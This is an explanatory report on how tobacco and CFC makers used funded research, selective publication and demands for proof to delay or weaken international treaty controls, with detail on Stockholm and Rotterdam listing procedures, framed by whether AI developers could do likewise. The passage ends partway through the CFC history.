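# How regulated industries have used scientific doubt to delay treaty listings, and whether AI developers could do the same

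## How treaties add items to their lists, and what manufactured doubt is

Several environmental and health treaties control dangerous substances through lists. Governments agree once on how to treat anything on the list, then decide over many years which items to add. Adding an item is called a listing, and it usually depends on scientific evidence that the item does harm. Companies that make or sell the item therefore have a stake in how strong that evidence looks. Makers of cigarettes, chlorofluorocarbons (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans), asbestos and PFAS (long-lasting chemicals that repel water and grease) have at various times paid for studies, withheld results or called for greater certainty while governments considered international controls. AI developers now hold much of the evidence about what their own models can do, so this history is relevant to any international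 rules for AI.

### Why treaties keep their lists in annexes

The list sits in an annex, which the member governments, or parties, can change without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. For example, the Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, lists those chemicals in its Annex III. The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Amendments* explains that a change to the main text binds only the governments that ratify it, and takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have done so. A new entry in Annex III needs no ratification. Once the Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of member governments, adopts the entry, it takes effect for every party on a date the COP sets.

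Annexes also divide the work. The treaty's main text sets out the political agreement and the criteria for listing. A review committee of government-designated experts assesses each candidate against those criteria and makes a recommendation, and then the COP decides. This gives scientific evidence a large role in each listing, though its final weight depends on the voting rules.

### The Stockholm Convention

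The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that last a long time in the environment, build up in living tissue, travel far from where they were released and cause harm. Governments adopted it in 2001 with twelve chemicals on its lists, and it now has 186 parties. Under Article 3, parties must end the production, use and trade of chemicals in Annex A, apart from any exemptions, and restrict those in Annex B (Centre for International Law, *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, 2001). Annex C lists unintentional by-products, whose release parties must reduce.

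Chlorpyrifos, a pesticide, went through the whole procedure between 2022 and 2025. Only a party to the treaty can nominate a chemical. The treaty's secretariat checks that the nomination contains the required basic data, then passes it to the 31-member review committee. The committee first screens the chemical for four properties: persistence, build-up in organisms, long-range transport and adverse effects. Chlorpyrifos passed this screening in January 2022, according to *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on United Nations environmental talks.

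The next step is the risk profile, a fuller scientific report that parties and observers can comment on. The committee uses it to decide whether the chemical, because it travels so far, is likely to do significant harm to health or the environment, "such that global action is warranted". In September 2022 some members questioned how severe the effects of chlorpyrifos were, and the committee put off its decision. It adopted the profile in October 2023. It then prepared a risk management evaluation, which compares possible control measures and their social and economic consequences. In September 2024 it recommended a listing, and the COP added chlorpyrifos to Annex A in May 2025, with a long list of exemptions.

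That one-year deferral probably didn't delay the COP's decision on chlorpyrifos. The COP did not meet between May 2023 and April 2025, and two groups of industrial chemicals that had passed the screening alongside chlorpyrifos and had their risk profiles adopted on time reached the same 2025 meeting. A delay in committee matters when it makes a candidate miss a COP, which can postpone the decision by two years.

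A producing country can stay outside a listing but cannot block it for others on its own, because neither the committee nor the COP needs unanimity. The committee must try for consensus, but as a last resort it can adopt a recommendation by two thirds of the members present and voting. The pesticide endosulfan went through all three stages on majority votes. The COP can also vote as a last resort, with a threshold of three quarters of the parties present and voting. A government that loses the vote has one year to notify the treaty's depositary that it does not accept the listing. Some parties declared when they joined that no new listing would bind them until they had ratified it.

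### The Rotterdam Convention

A Rotterdam listing makes a chemical subject to "prior informed consent" but does not ban it. Each government receives information about the hazard and states whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must ensure that their companies comply with that decision. The treaty has 167 parties and, according to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Annex III Chemicals*, lists 57 chemicals.

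The procedure begins with national law. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment must notify the secretariat within ninety days of the measure taking effect. One such notice is not enough. Under the treaty text that the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat (2015) published, the file moves to the Chemical Review Committee, Rotterdam's review committee, only when complete notices have arrived from at least two of the treaty's geographical regions. (A developing country that has trouble with a severely hazardous pesticide formulation can propose it alone, by a separate route.)

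The committee reviews the national decisions behind the notices rather than assessing the chemical's dangers from scratch. It checks whether each government acted to protect health or the environment, and whether it first carried out a risk evaluation that used recognised scientific methods and took account of how people use the chemical in that country. The committee also considers whether the measure cut use or risk, whether the reasons for it apply beyond a limited area, and whether international trade in the chemical continues. If it recommends a listing, it drafts a guidance document for importing countries and sends the recommendation and the draft to the COP.

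Listing a chemical in Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention requires consensus, so a listing fails if any party formally objects, and the treaty does not provide for a vote instead. In 2017, the COP's eighth meeting found that every requirement for listing carbosulfan, another pesticide, had been met (United Nations, 2025). Governments still could not agree to list it in 2022, and did so only in May 2025. The listing took effect that October. According to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III*, governments had until 21 July 2026 to state whether they would consent to imports, refuse them or set conditions. A government that refuses must also block imports from every other source and stop domestic production for the home market, so it cannot use the treaty to protect a local manufacturer.

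Under the Rotterdam Convention, a single government can keep a pesticide off the list, but three quarters of the parties can amend the treaty itself. In 2023, supporters of listing the blocked chemicals tried to use the amendment rule to get around this. They proposed a new annex for chemicals that the COP had confirmed met the criteria but had then failed to list (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2023). The annex's consent rules would bind only the governments that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) records.

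In the same fortnight of 2025, the Stockholm and Rotterdam COPs both considered listing chlorpyrifos. The Stockholm COP agreed to eliminate it, while the Rotterdam COP could not agree to the much milder step of asking importers for consent. The toxicology was the same, but only the Stockholm Convention let reluctant governments use exemptions or opt out.

### Where delay can enter

Companies have no vote under either treaty, but they can attend as observers, usually through trade associations. The 2025 meeting of the Stockholm committee drew 30 members and 109 observers, including governments, campaign groups, and associations of drug, car and aircraft manufacturers. To slow a listing, a company has to influence the evidence that reaches the experts or the governments that decide.

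The least visible opportunity for delay comes before nomination. A Stockholm nomination needs data on persistence and harm, and if only the manufacturer has good studies, a government may have nothing to submit. Under Rotterdam, whatever slows a national ban also slows the international procedure, because the committee receives nothing until countries in two regions have acted. If a manufacturer withdraws a product from a national market, the treaty counts this as a ban only where there is clear evidence that the purpose was to protect health or the environment, so a withdrawal on stated commercial grounds may produce no notice.

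Delay at the criteria stage can last much longer than it did for chlorpyrifos. The Stockholm committee spent ten years on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, before recommending them for listing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes this partly to their many different uses. Under the Rotterdam Convention, files can stall even if no company disputes the science. In September 2025 the Rotterdam committee reviewed 35 national notices on 18 pesticides. Many failed, according to IISD's *CRC-21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape*, because the government had not based its ban on a risk evaluation of local conditions. The committee deferred five more because members disagreed about what counts as such an evaluation.

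The two treaties differ at the final decision. The Stockholm COP has listed all 22 pollutants that its committee recommended, so an opponent who wants no listing at all has to win in committee. Under Rotterdam, the COP is the main obstacle, and chrysotile asbestos, first proposed in 2006, is still not listed. Doubt about harm is only one of the reasons governments have given for blocking chemicals there. When the COP put off a decision on the weedkiller paraquat in 2013, opponents had concerns about the science, the alternatives and the effects on trade, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment body.

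Exemptions can postpone the effect of a listing after everyone has agreed to it. A specific exemption under the Stockholm Convention temporarily permits continued use of a listed substance for a named purpose. It normally expires five years after the listing takes effect, but the COP can extend it by up to five more years. The exemptions can be broad. Those for decabromodiphenyl ether, a flame retardant listed in 2017, covered certain vehicle parts, aircraft, some textiles, plastic housings in home appliances and foam for insulating buildings.

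In 2025 the COP granted exemptions that the review committee had not recommended. It also reopened an existing listing for the first time, to add an exemption for the plastics additive UV-328. The International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group, complained that governments had added many of the exemptions "just in case". Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member of the committee, said they arose because some countries had looked into their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee had finished, and some sectors, such as defence, had not supplied information in time. Late information can give an industry several more years of sales, even if nobody intended the delay.

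### Telling manufactured doubt from honest disagreement

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or exaggerates to delay or weaken regulation. The intent is hard to establish because outsiders cannot observe it, but they can look for four things that tend to accompany it.

The most telling sign of manufactured doubt is private knowledge that contradicts public claims. If a company's scientists reported that a product caused tumours, and a year later its executives told regulators that no evidence of harm existed, the doubt was not sincere. But a worried memo from one toxicologist is not the settled view of a firm, and an early finding may have been weak when it was written down. Internal papers also tend to surface through lawsuits and leaks, often decades late, so their absence is little evidence that the doubt in a recent dispute is sincere.

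Hidden funding is easier to establish. Readers can take a manufacturer's funding of a study into account only if they know about it. Both review committees require their members to declare conflicts of interest, but an outside study may not show who commissioned it. A sponsored result can still be right, but hiding the sponsorship suggests that the sponsor expected people to trust the result less if they knew.

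Selective publication can mislead without false statements. Suppose a company runs ten studies and publishes only the three that found no harm. Each of the three may be sound, but anyone who reads only those will underestimate the evidence of harm. To detect this, an investigator needs a list of all the studies that were started, which is seldom available unless they had to be registered beforehand.

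The last sign is that objectors raise their standard of proof as evidence arrives. For example, they ask for animal studies, receive them, and then ask for human studies. Meeting records make this fairly easy to trace, but it is also the easiest sign to misread, because a good study often raises new questions. It is stronger evidence of manufactured doubt when the new demand goes beyond what the treaty requires, or when the objector will not name any result that would be enough.

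A dispute in the Stockholm committee in 2025 shows how hard the judgement can be. The candidates for listing were brominated relatives of dioxins, toxic by-products of waste burning, recycling and the manufacture of some flame retardants. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and data exist for only some of them. The drafters had filled gaps by "read-across", inferring a chemical's toxicity from that of close relatives. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, called the evidence fragmented and argued that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to proceed. Amit Raj of India cited studies that described the substances as little understood, though he had not shared them with the committee beforehand. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the objectors to show that the criteria were not met, and then asked what further information would satisfy them.

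Xiao answered that there were no studies of cancer in humans and that nobody had ruled out local sources of the pollution. But under the treaty, harm to either health or the environment is enough, as the chair confirmed, so a demand for human evidence went further than the text. Several of those present also relied on the clause in Article 8 that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". Fifteen members favoured adopting the risk profile while collecting more data. Xiao opposed a vote, the chair did not call one, and the committee deferred the decision for a year and asked for evidence on the link between long-range transport and harm to people. A revised draft was on the agenda for September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026).

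None of this establishes bad faith. Nobody sells these by-products, though controlling them would cost money, and Xiao openly raised the cost of monitoring. The gaps in the evidence were real, and the scientist who presented the draft conceded that the data were fragmented. Experts who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much proof a worldwide control needs, because they must weigh the risk of wasting money by acting too early against the harm to people from acting too late. A demand for more evidence begins to look like manufactured doubt when it comes with one of the other signs, such as when the person making it already has the missing study.

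Showing that manufactured doubt delayed a listing requires evidence both that a company manufactured the doubt and that it changed the position of governments or experts who would otherwise have acted. The second kind of evidence is necessary because a government that wants to protect a factory can block a listing under the Rotterdam Convention without believing, or even mentioning, the company's science.

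## Tobacco companies' research and the tobacco treaty, 1953 to 2026

Cigarette makers were paying for scientific doubt about fifty years before the first tobacco treaty. In 1950, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a landmark article linking smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in December 1953 to plan a response, and turned to John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

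In public, the companies said the committee would fund independent research on whether smoking caused lung cancer. Bero's chapter, *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, reports that internal documents of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson show the committee's real purpose was to convince people that nobody had proved the hazards of smoking. Bero co-authored several of the studies that the chapter reviews, and the American Cancer Society and a University of California tobacco research programme funded the work. Much of the account rests on the companies' own papers, which whistle-blowers began to circulate in the mid-1990s. A 1998 settlement with 46 American states then released millions more. Few other industries have had to open their files like this, so tobacco may look unusually bad partly because outsiders can see more of its records.

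### How research can create doubt without false data

The simplest way for a sponsor to influence research is to choose the question. The committee's scientific board consisted of respected researchers but did not review every project. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council gave at least $14.6 million to "special projects". The companies' law firms also paid for research, including studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of how stress and low-protein diets affect health. Any of these studies could be accurate, but a regulator who sees many papers on other causes of disease may conclude that the role of smoking is still an open question, even if none of the papers tested it. *The Science for Profit Model*, an analysis of how corporations influence science, describes such work as potentially sound in its methods but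 certain to produce "safe" results because of its focus.

The Center for Indoor Air Research, which Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded in 1988, funded two groups of projects. Scientists reviewed one group, which received $11.2 million from 1989 to 1993, and 70 per cent of those projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed the other, which received $4 million. Almost two thirds of the executives' projects concerned second-hand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed in rather than its effects on health. Bero suggests that the scientists' projects gave the center credibility, while the executives' projects produced material for hearings and lawsuits. Six researchers funded by the center testified at government hearings, and all their statements supported the industry's position that second-hand smoke was harmless.

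A study's results also depend on what it compares and where. A researcher who measures smoke in airy restaurants will correctly report low levels, but those measurements are of little use for estimating levels in a crowded bar. For one study that the center funded, the industry's trade association chose where the team took measurements. A later study by the same organisation concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses cited it to several government agencies. A congressional subcommittee found that data in the later study had also been altered and fabricated.

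The companies also cared about whose name was on a paper. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of wives of non-smokers. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* traces the industry's effort to produce a credible rival study. The industry's main criticism of Hirayama's study was reasonable in principle. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so if some of the wives had smoked and denied it, their own smoking could explain part of the extra cancer.

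Tobacco companies therefore paid for a Japanese study of this problem. Japanese investigators put their names to the project, but an American law firm managed it and a tobacco industry scientist supervised the research. The paper appeared in 1995 with Peter Lee, an industry consultant, as its only author. It acknowledged tobacco company funding but did not disclose the roles of the lawyers and the scientist. One of the Japanese investigators, E. Yano, had kept the original data and later reported that Lee had left out results that did not support the industry's criticism. The conclusion changed when those results were included.

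Companies can also withhold results. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a German laboratory, INBIFO, and hired the Swedish professor Ragnar Rylander to coordinate its work. Rylander reported the findings to executives in the United States, who decided which ones to release. Studies indicating that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales went unpublished, while a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea was published. A University of Geneva inquiry concluded in 2004 that Rylander had acted as an agent of the industry rather than as an independent researcher.

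The companies often spread findings they favoured by sponsoring conferences and publishing the proceedings. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from symposia on passive smoking with 100 articles from scientific journals. About 46 per cent of the symposium articles agreed with the industry that tobacco was not harmful, against 20 per cent of the journal articles. Only 22 per cent of the symposium articles disclosed their funding, against 60 per cent of the journal articles. The symposium articles were not peer reviewed, but the industry cited them to regulators as though they were.

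In the 1990s Philip Morris also tried to change the standard of proof. It lobbied in Europe for rules of "good epidemiological practice", under which policymakers would disregard any relative risk below 2, that is, any finding that an exposure less than doubled the rate of a disease. The largest European study of passive smoking later put the increase in lung cancer at 16 per cent, a relative risk of 1.16. Policymakers following the proposed rule would have disregarded that figure however many studies confirmed it. The European Union had not adopted the rule when Bero's chapter appeared.

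### The 1998 study of review articles

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published the best-known measurement of the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers, and found 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. Before they began, they predicted that the reviews finding no harm would tend to be poor in quality, to lack peer review and to have authors with ties to the industry. Only the prediction about industry ties held up. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported how the reviews divided:

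| Authors' ties to the tobacco industry | Reviews | Found passive smoking not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome while holding the other factors constant. Bero's chapter reproduces the results. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a factor was unrelated to finding no harm.

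| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry sponsorship | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Quality score | 1.5 | below 0.1 to 67.5 |
| No peer review | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
| Review of lung cancer, against other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 10.3 |
| Review of heart disease, against other outcomes | 1.6 | 0.2 to 14.7 |
| Year of publication | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

Reviews by authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other reviews to find no harm (94 per cent against 13). Many readers have misunderstood the figure of 88.4, which is a ratio of odds. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5, for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, for the others. The first figure is about 94 times the second, and adjusting for the other factors brings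 the ratio to 88.4. The BMJ wrongly described reviews by authors with ties as "88 times more likely" to find no harm, and Bero's own chapter makes a similar mistake with "about 90 times". The confidence interval is wide because only two of the 31 reviews with industry ties reached a different conclusion, but even its lower end indicates a strong association.

The study is much less informative about quality, because the interval for the quality score is so wide that the study could have missed a large effect in either direction. Still, Bero reports that research on other industries has found no consistent link between sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods. A committee that screens papers for sound methods may therefore fail to remove most of the funding effect.

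The correlation does not show how the effect arises. Companies may hire people who already doubt the harm, or they may change what their authors write, and there is evidence of both. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, described projects designed to find scientists and doctors who could serve as industry witnesses. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* documents a case of a company influencing what authors wrote. It compares two drafts of a review funded by Philip Morris with the published version. The first draft treated second-hand smoke as an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. After company executives commented, the authors described its role as less well established. One review cannot show how often this happened.

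The case against the 29 reviews comes from the research on passive smoking, since an author's funding does not prove a review wrong. By 1986 that research had led both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences to conclude that second-hand smoke causes disease.

The figures show how much sponsorship can change the apparent balance of scientific opinion. Among reviews by authors without industry ties, 13 per cent found no harm. Adding the 31 reviews by authors with ties raises the share to 37 per cent. Someone who judged scientific opinion by counting all the reviews would see a live controversy instead of a small dissenting minority. About three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who paid for the work, so a reader could not easily have corrected for sponsorship.

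### Campaigns against international health bodies

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), began a large European study of passive smoking and lung cancer in 1988. Philip Morris feared the results would lead to smoking restrictions in Europe. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reconstructs the company's response from company documents and interviews with IARC's investigators. Philip Morris led an industry-wide plan to commission competing research, influence press coverage and lobby governments. IARC's study cost $2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend as much in one year, and up to $4 million on research. According to California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO*, the company listed its aims in a 1993 document as "delaying the progress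 and/or release of the study", influencing the wording of its conclusions and neutralising unwelcome results.

IARC published the study in 1998. It estimated that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16 per cent, in line with earlier research. But the study had too few participants for the result to be statistically significant, so the data were also compatible with no increase. Two British newspapers reported that WHO had suppressed the findings because they showed no risk, and the tobacco industry took up the story. The newspapers and the industry treated a failure to rule out chance as evidence of safety. A small study can be inconclusive on its own and still add weight to others that point the same way.

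The companies did not stop IARC's study, and it is hard to say whether the confusion about its result delayed any European law. The evidence of delay is stronger for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992, after the industry had submitted a large volume of criticism. Bero concedes that some of the criticism was valid and improved the report, but thinks that the volume probably delayed its release. In 1998 the companies successfully challenged the assessment in court on procedural grounds. Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks, in a contribution to the same chapter, add that the dispute over the assessment continued until 2002 and held back protective laws.

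In the mid-1990s British American Tobacco tried to change the rules by which European institutions make policy. Its managers wanted the European Union to require a "structured risk assessment" before regulating, with strict rules on which studies counted. They believed this would rule out smoking restrictions that rested on evidence of risk. The company knew that a campaign with visible tobacco links would probably fail, so it worked through a Brussels think tank and recruited oil, chemical and drug companies. Smith, Gilmore and Fooks conclude that the campaign contributed to treaty changes in 1997, which the company called "an important victory". The changes obliged the European Commission to consult widely and keep burdens on business low.

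Tobacco companies also targeted WHO. In 2000 a committee of experts that had examined company documents reported that the companies had worked for years to subvert WHO's efforts on smoking. WHO's *Tobacco industry interference with tobacco control* (2008) summarises the committee's findings. WHO was reporting on its own opponents, but the evidence came from their files. The companies had formed improper relationships with WHO staff, used their financial power, worked through other United Nations agencies, and tried to discredit WHO and its officials. They had also used front groups and trade unions, staged media events to draw attention away from WHO's initiatives, monitored the organisation and distorted its research.

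Most of these tactics had little to do with science. An official who owes the industry a favour, or a finance ministry that fears losing revenue, can delay a policy without doubting that smoking kills. The committee made 58 recommendations, and in 2001 WHO's member states unanimously urged governments to be aware of any ties between the industry and their own delegates.

### How the companies tried to shape the treaty

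WHO's member states were by then negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which they adopted in 2003. The treaty has no list of substances and has covered tobacco products from the outset, committing governments to a range of measures, so companies had no listing to delay. The tobacco case therefore concerns the making of the treaty and the technical guidelines that governments write afterwards.

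Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, compared companies' internal documents with official records of the negotiations to learn how the industry tried to undermine the treaty. The companies argued that it would damage economies, conflict with trade agreements and infringe national sovereignty. They portrayed tobacco control as a concern of rich countries, questioned WHO's authority to lead the negotiations, and offered corporate social responsibility as an alternative. To promote these arguments, they lobbied delegations, enlisted allies, including scientists and news outlets, and called for consultations that could delay decisions and give the industry a part in them.

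Doubt about whether smoking is harmful played little part in this campaign. Formal negotiations lasted less than three years, which is quick for a global treaty, so manufactured doubt cannot explain much delay at that stage. It probably mattered more in the decades before, when it weakened the case for national laws and left little for an international agreement to build on. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes "significant delays" in addressing the harm from tobacco to the industry's disinformation. The claim is plausible, but governments also had tax revenue, farmers and state-owned cigarette factories to protect, and the effects of these interests are hard to separate from those of the disinformation.

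Scientific evidence matters more when governments write technical guidelines. Articles 9 and 10 of the treaty cover the contents of tobacco products and what companies must disclose about them. WHO FCTC's *Partial guidelines for implementation of Articles 9 and 10* is, as its title indicates, incomplete. Such rules depend on measurement methods, which the industry helped set before the treaty existed.

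The International Organization for Standardization adopted methods for measuring tar and nicotine that a tobacco industry research body had proposed and supplied the evidence for. The methods use a machine that takes puffs of a fixed size, so it records low levels for "light" cigarettes, but people who smoke them tend to puff harder or more often to get their usual dose of nicotine. Bero reports that the standards wrongly implied that low-tar cigarettes were better for health. If a treaty guideline adopted such a method, it would carry the error into national law without anyone having to dispute that smoking causes cancer.

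### Article 5.3 and its limits

Governments responded to the industry's tactics in Article 5.3 of the treaty, which obliges parties, within the limits of their own laws, to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other "vested interests". *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the first provision of its kind in an international treaty. In 2008 the COP adopted guidelines for applying Article 5.3, with 8 general and 34 specific recommendations.

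The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and to make those meetings public. They say governments should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, keep its employees off tobacco policy bodies and COP delegations, and give it no special privileges. Governments should also require companies to report on their business, including their lobbying and political donations. The same rules apply to state-owned tobacco companies. These rules are much stricter than those of the chemical treaties, which admit manufacturers' associations as observers and ask committee members to declare their interests.

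Article 5.3 allows some contact between governments and tobacco companies. A regulator can ask a company for information or hear it at a public consultation, and the company can go to court. Companies can also fund and publish research, so a company with no access to the health ministry can still reach it through the scientific literature. The guidelines control who takes part in making policy, but they do not cover how a government should weigh industry-funded studies.

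American courts and settlements did more to restrict the research bodies. The 1998 settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. Two years later Philip Morris set up a research programme with a similar structure to the center's, and three of its six advisory board members had previous ties to the center. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that in 2006 a federal court barred US-based companies from re-creating the dissolved bodies in form or function.

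Most governments have applied Article 5.3 only in part. Fooks and colleagues compared the laws, codes and reports of 155 parties with 24 of the specific recommendations. Two thirds of the parties said they had taken measures under the article, but across all 155, governments had acted on only 16 per cent of the recommendations, even when the researchers gave full credit for partial action. Of the parties that had taken some action, 83 per cent had introduced less than a third of the recommendations.

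Many of the measures counted as implementation came from older laws on political donations or civil servants' conflicts of interest. Measures that governments introduced because of the treaty usually applied only to the health ministry and seldom mentioned third parties acting for the industry. A company could therefore approach the finance ministry, or send a trade association. Governments also tended to neglect the recommendations that would have helped them monitor the industry.

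These figures may be too low. The researchers relied heavily on governments' own reports, which often gave little detail. They also wrote to the 104 parties that had claimed to have taken action, using machine translation where necessary, and received 15 replies. They could easily have missed a ministry that routinely refuses to meet cigarette companies but has no written rule against it. But a new minister may drop an unwritten practice, so the lack of formal rules is a weakness even where practice is good.

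Tobacco companies argue that excluding them is unfair because they are legal businesses that must carry out the rules, and that they know more than any ministry about how their products work. During the treaty negotiations, they presented consultation with affected businesses as part of good governance. Smith, Gilmore and Fooks accept some of this. They consider it legitimate for companies to contribute to discussions of scientific evidence, as long as their influence is transparent, proportionate and compatible with public welfare.

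An argument against cooperating with tobacco companies is that governments have already tried it, with poor results. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document for a large tobacco company based in Britain, which indicates that companies knew voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work, and promoted them to forestall binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Youth smoking prevention programmes, which companies typically ran with governments, either had no effect or increased smoking.

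This is a strong argument against partnership, though a weaker one against listening to companies at all. Governments need the technical information that companies hold, but they can require it by law without giving the companies a role in deciding what to do with it.

The dispute now centres on e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. Companies present these products as less harmful substitutes for cigarettes. If they are right, their commercial interests now conflict less sharply with public health. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1 per cent of the studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7 per cent of those with tobacco industry funding. "Potential harm" is a low threshold that a product much safer than a cigarette could still meet. The gap shows that funding strongly predicts a study's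 conclusion here too, but not how many smokers would benefit from switching.

The agenda for the COP's November 2025 meeting in Geneva included the industry's use of the harm reduction argument, under an item that also cited Article 5.3. National governments remain responsible for implementing the article, and even those with long experience of tobacco control have gaps. *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying* (Almeida, August 2026) reports on a study in which researchers interviewed politicians, public health experts and political journalists in New Zealand. They found that the country had not fully implemented Article 5.3 and that some of the politicians did not know what it required.

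## Makers of chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1990

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the first fluorinated chemicals that governments listed in a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, originally controlled five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. By then, CFC makers had spent more than a decade asking for stronger proof of harm. Much of the uncertainty they pointed to was real. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, publicly supported a treaty a year before governments agreed on one.

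### The 1974 hypothesis and the demand for proof

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could deplete the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that little in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and possibly crop damage.

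DuPont, which also made PFAS, had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its vice-president Raymond McCarthy told Congress in 1974 that the theory of ozone depletion by CFCs was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). In a June 1975 *New York Times* advertisement, the company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that some CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. A campaign group's paper, *Du Pont*, cites both this promise and a trade magazine's report from the following month, in which the company's chairman called the theory "utter nonsense".

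The promise did not specify what evidence would count or who would judge it. Meanwhile, DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for research, and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) reconstructed this strategy in *There's Money in the Air* with help from DuPont officials, so their account depends partly on what the company chose to tell them.

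CFC makers paid for relevant research through a joint programme, which they had started at DuPont's invitation in 1972, two years before the hypothesis appeared. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), the programme's own summary, put its cost by June 1985 at about $18.3 million. Most of the projects measured chemical reactions or gases in the stratosphere, or modelled the atmosphere. Unlike the work tobacco companies had funded on other causes of disease, this programme addressed the disputed question, and it largely followed research priorities set by the US National Academy of Sciences. The summary listed projects in progress as well as finished ones, which made it harder for an unwelcome study to disappear unnoticed.

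By 1985 the makers accepted that the theory deserved serious concern. They still insisted that any scientific consensus rest on convincing measurements, "not theory alone", and said there was time to make those measurements without significant risk to the public.

### Which demands were reasonable

Nobody in the 1970s had observed a change in global ozone that could settle whether CFCs were depleting it. Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* lists other gaps in knowledge at the time: unknown chemical reactions, natural processes that might remove CFCs before they reached the stratosphere, and crude models of the atmosphere. Forecasts of the eventual ozone loss changed a great deal.

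| Date | Forecast by | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Rowland and Molina | 7 to 13% |
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% |
| 1979–80 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% |
| 1982–83 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 4% |

The first figure comes from Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article. According to Reason, by 1984 the academy thought total ozone might even increase. Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980) gives the next two figures and describes a British government report that expressed doubt about whether such estimates meant much. The last figure is from Maxwell and Briscoe. Because the estimates changed so much, it was reasonable to ask for better data on the chemistry and to delay briefly while scientists collected them.

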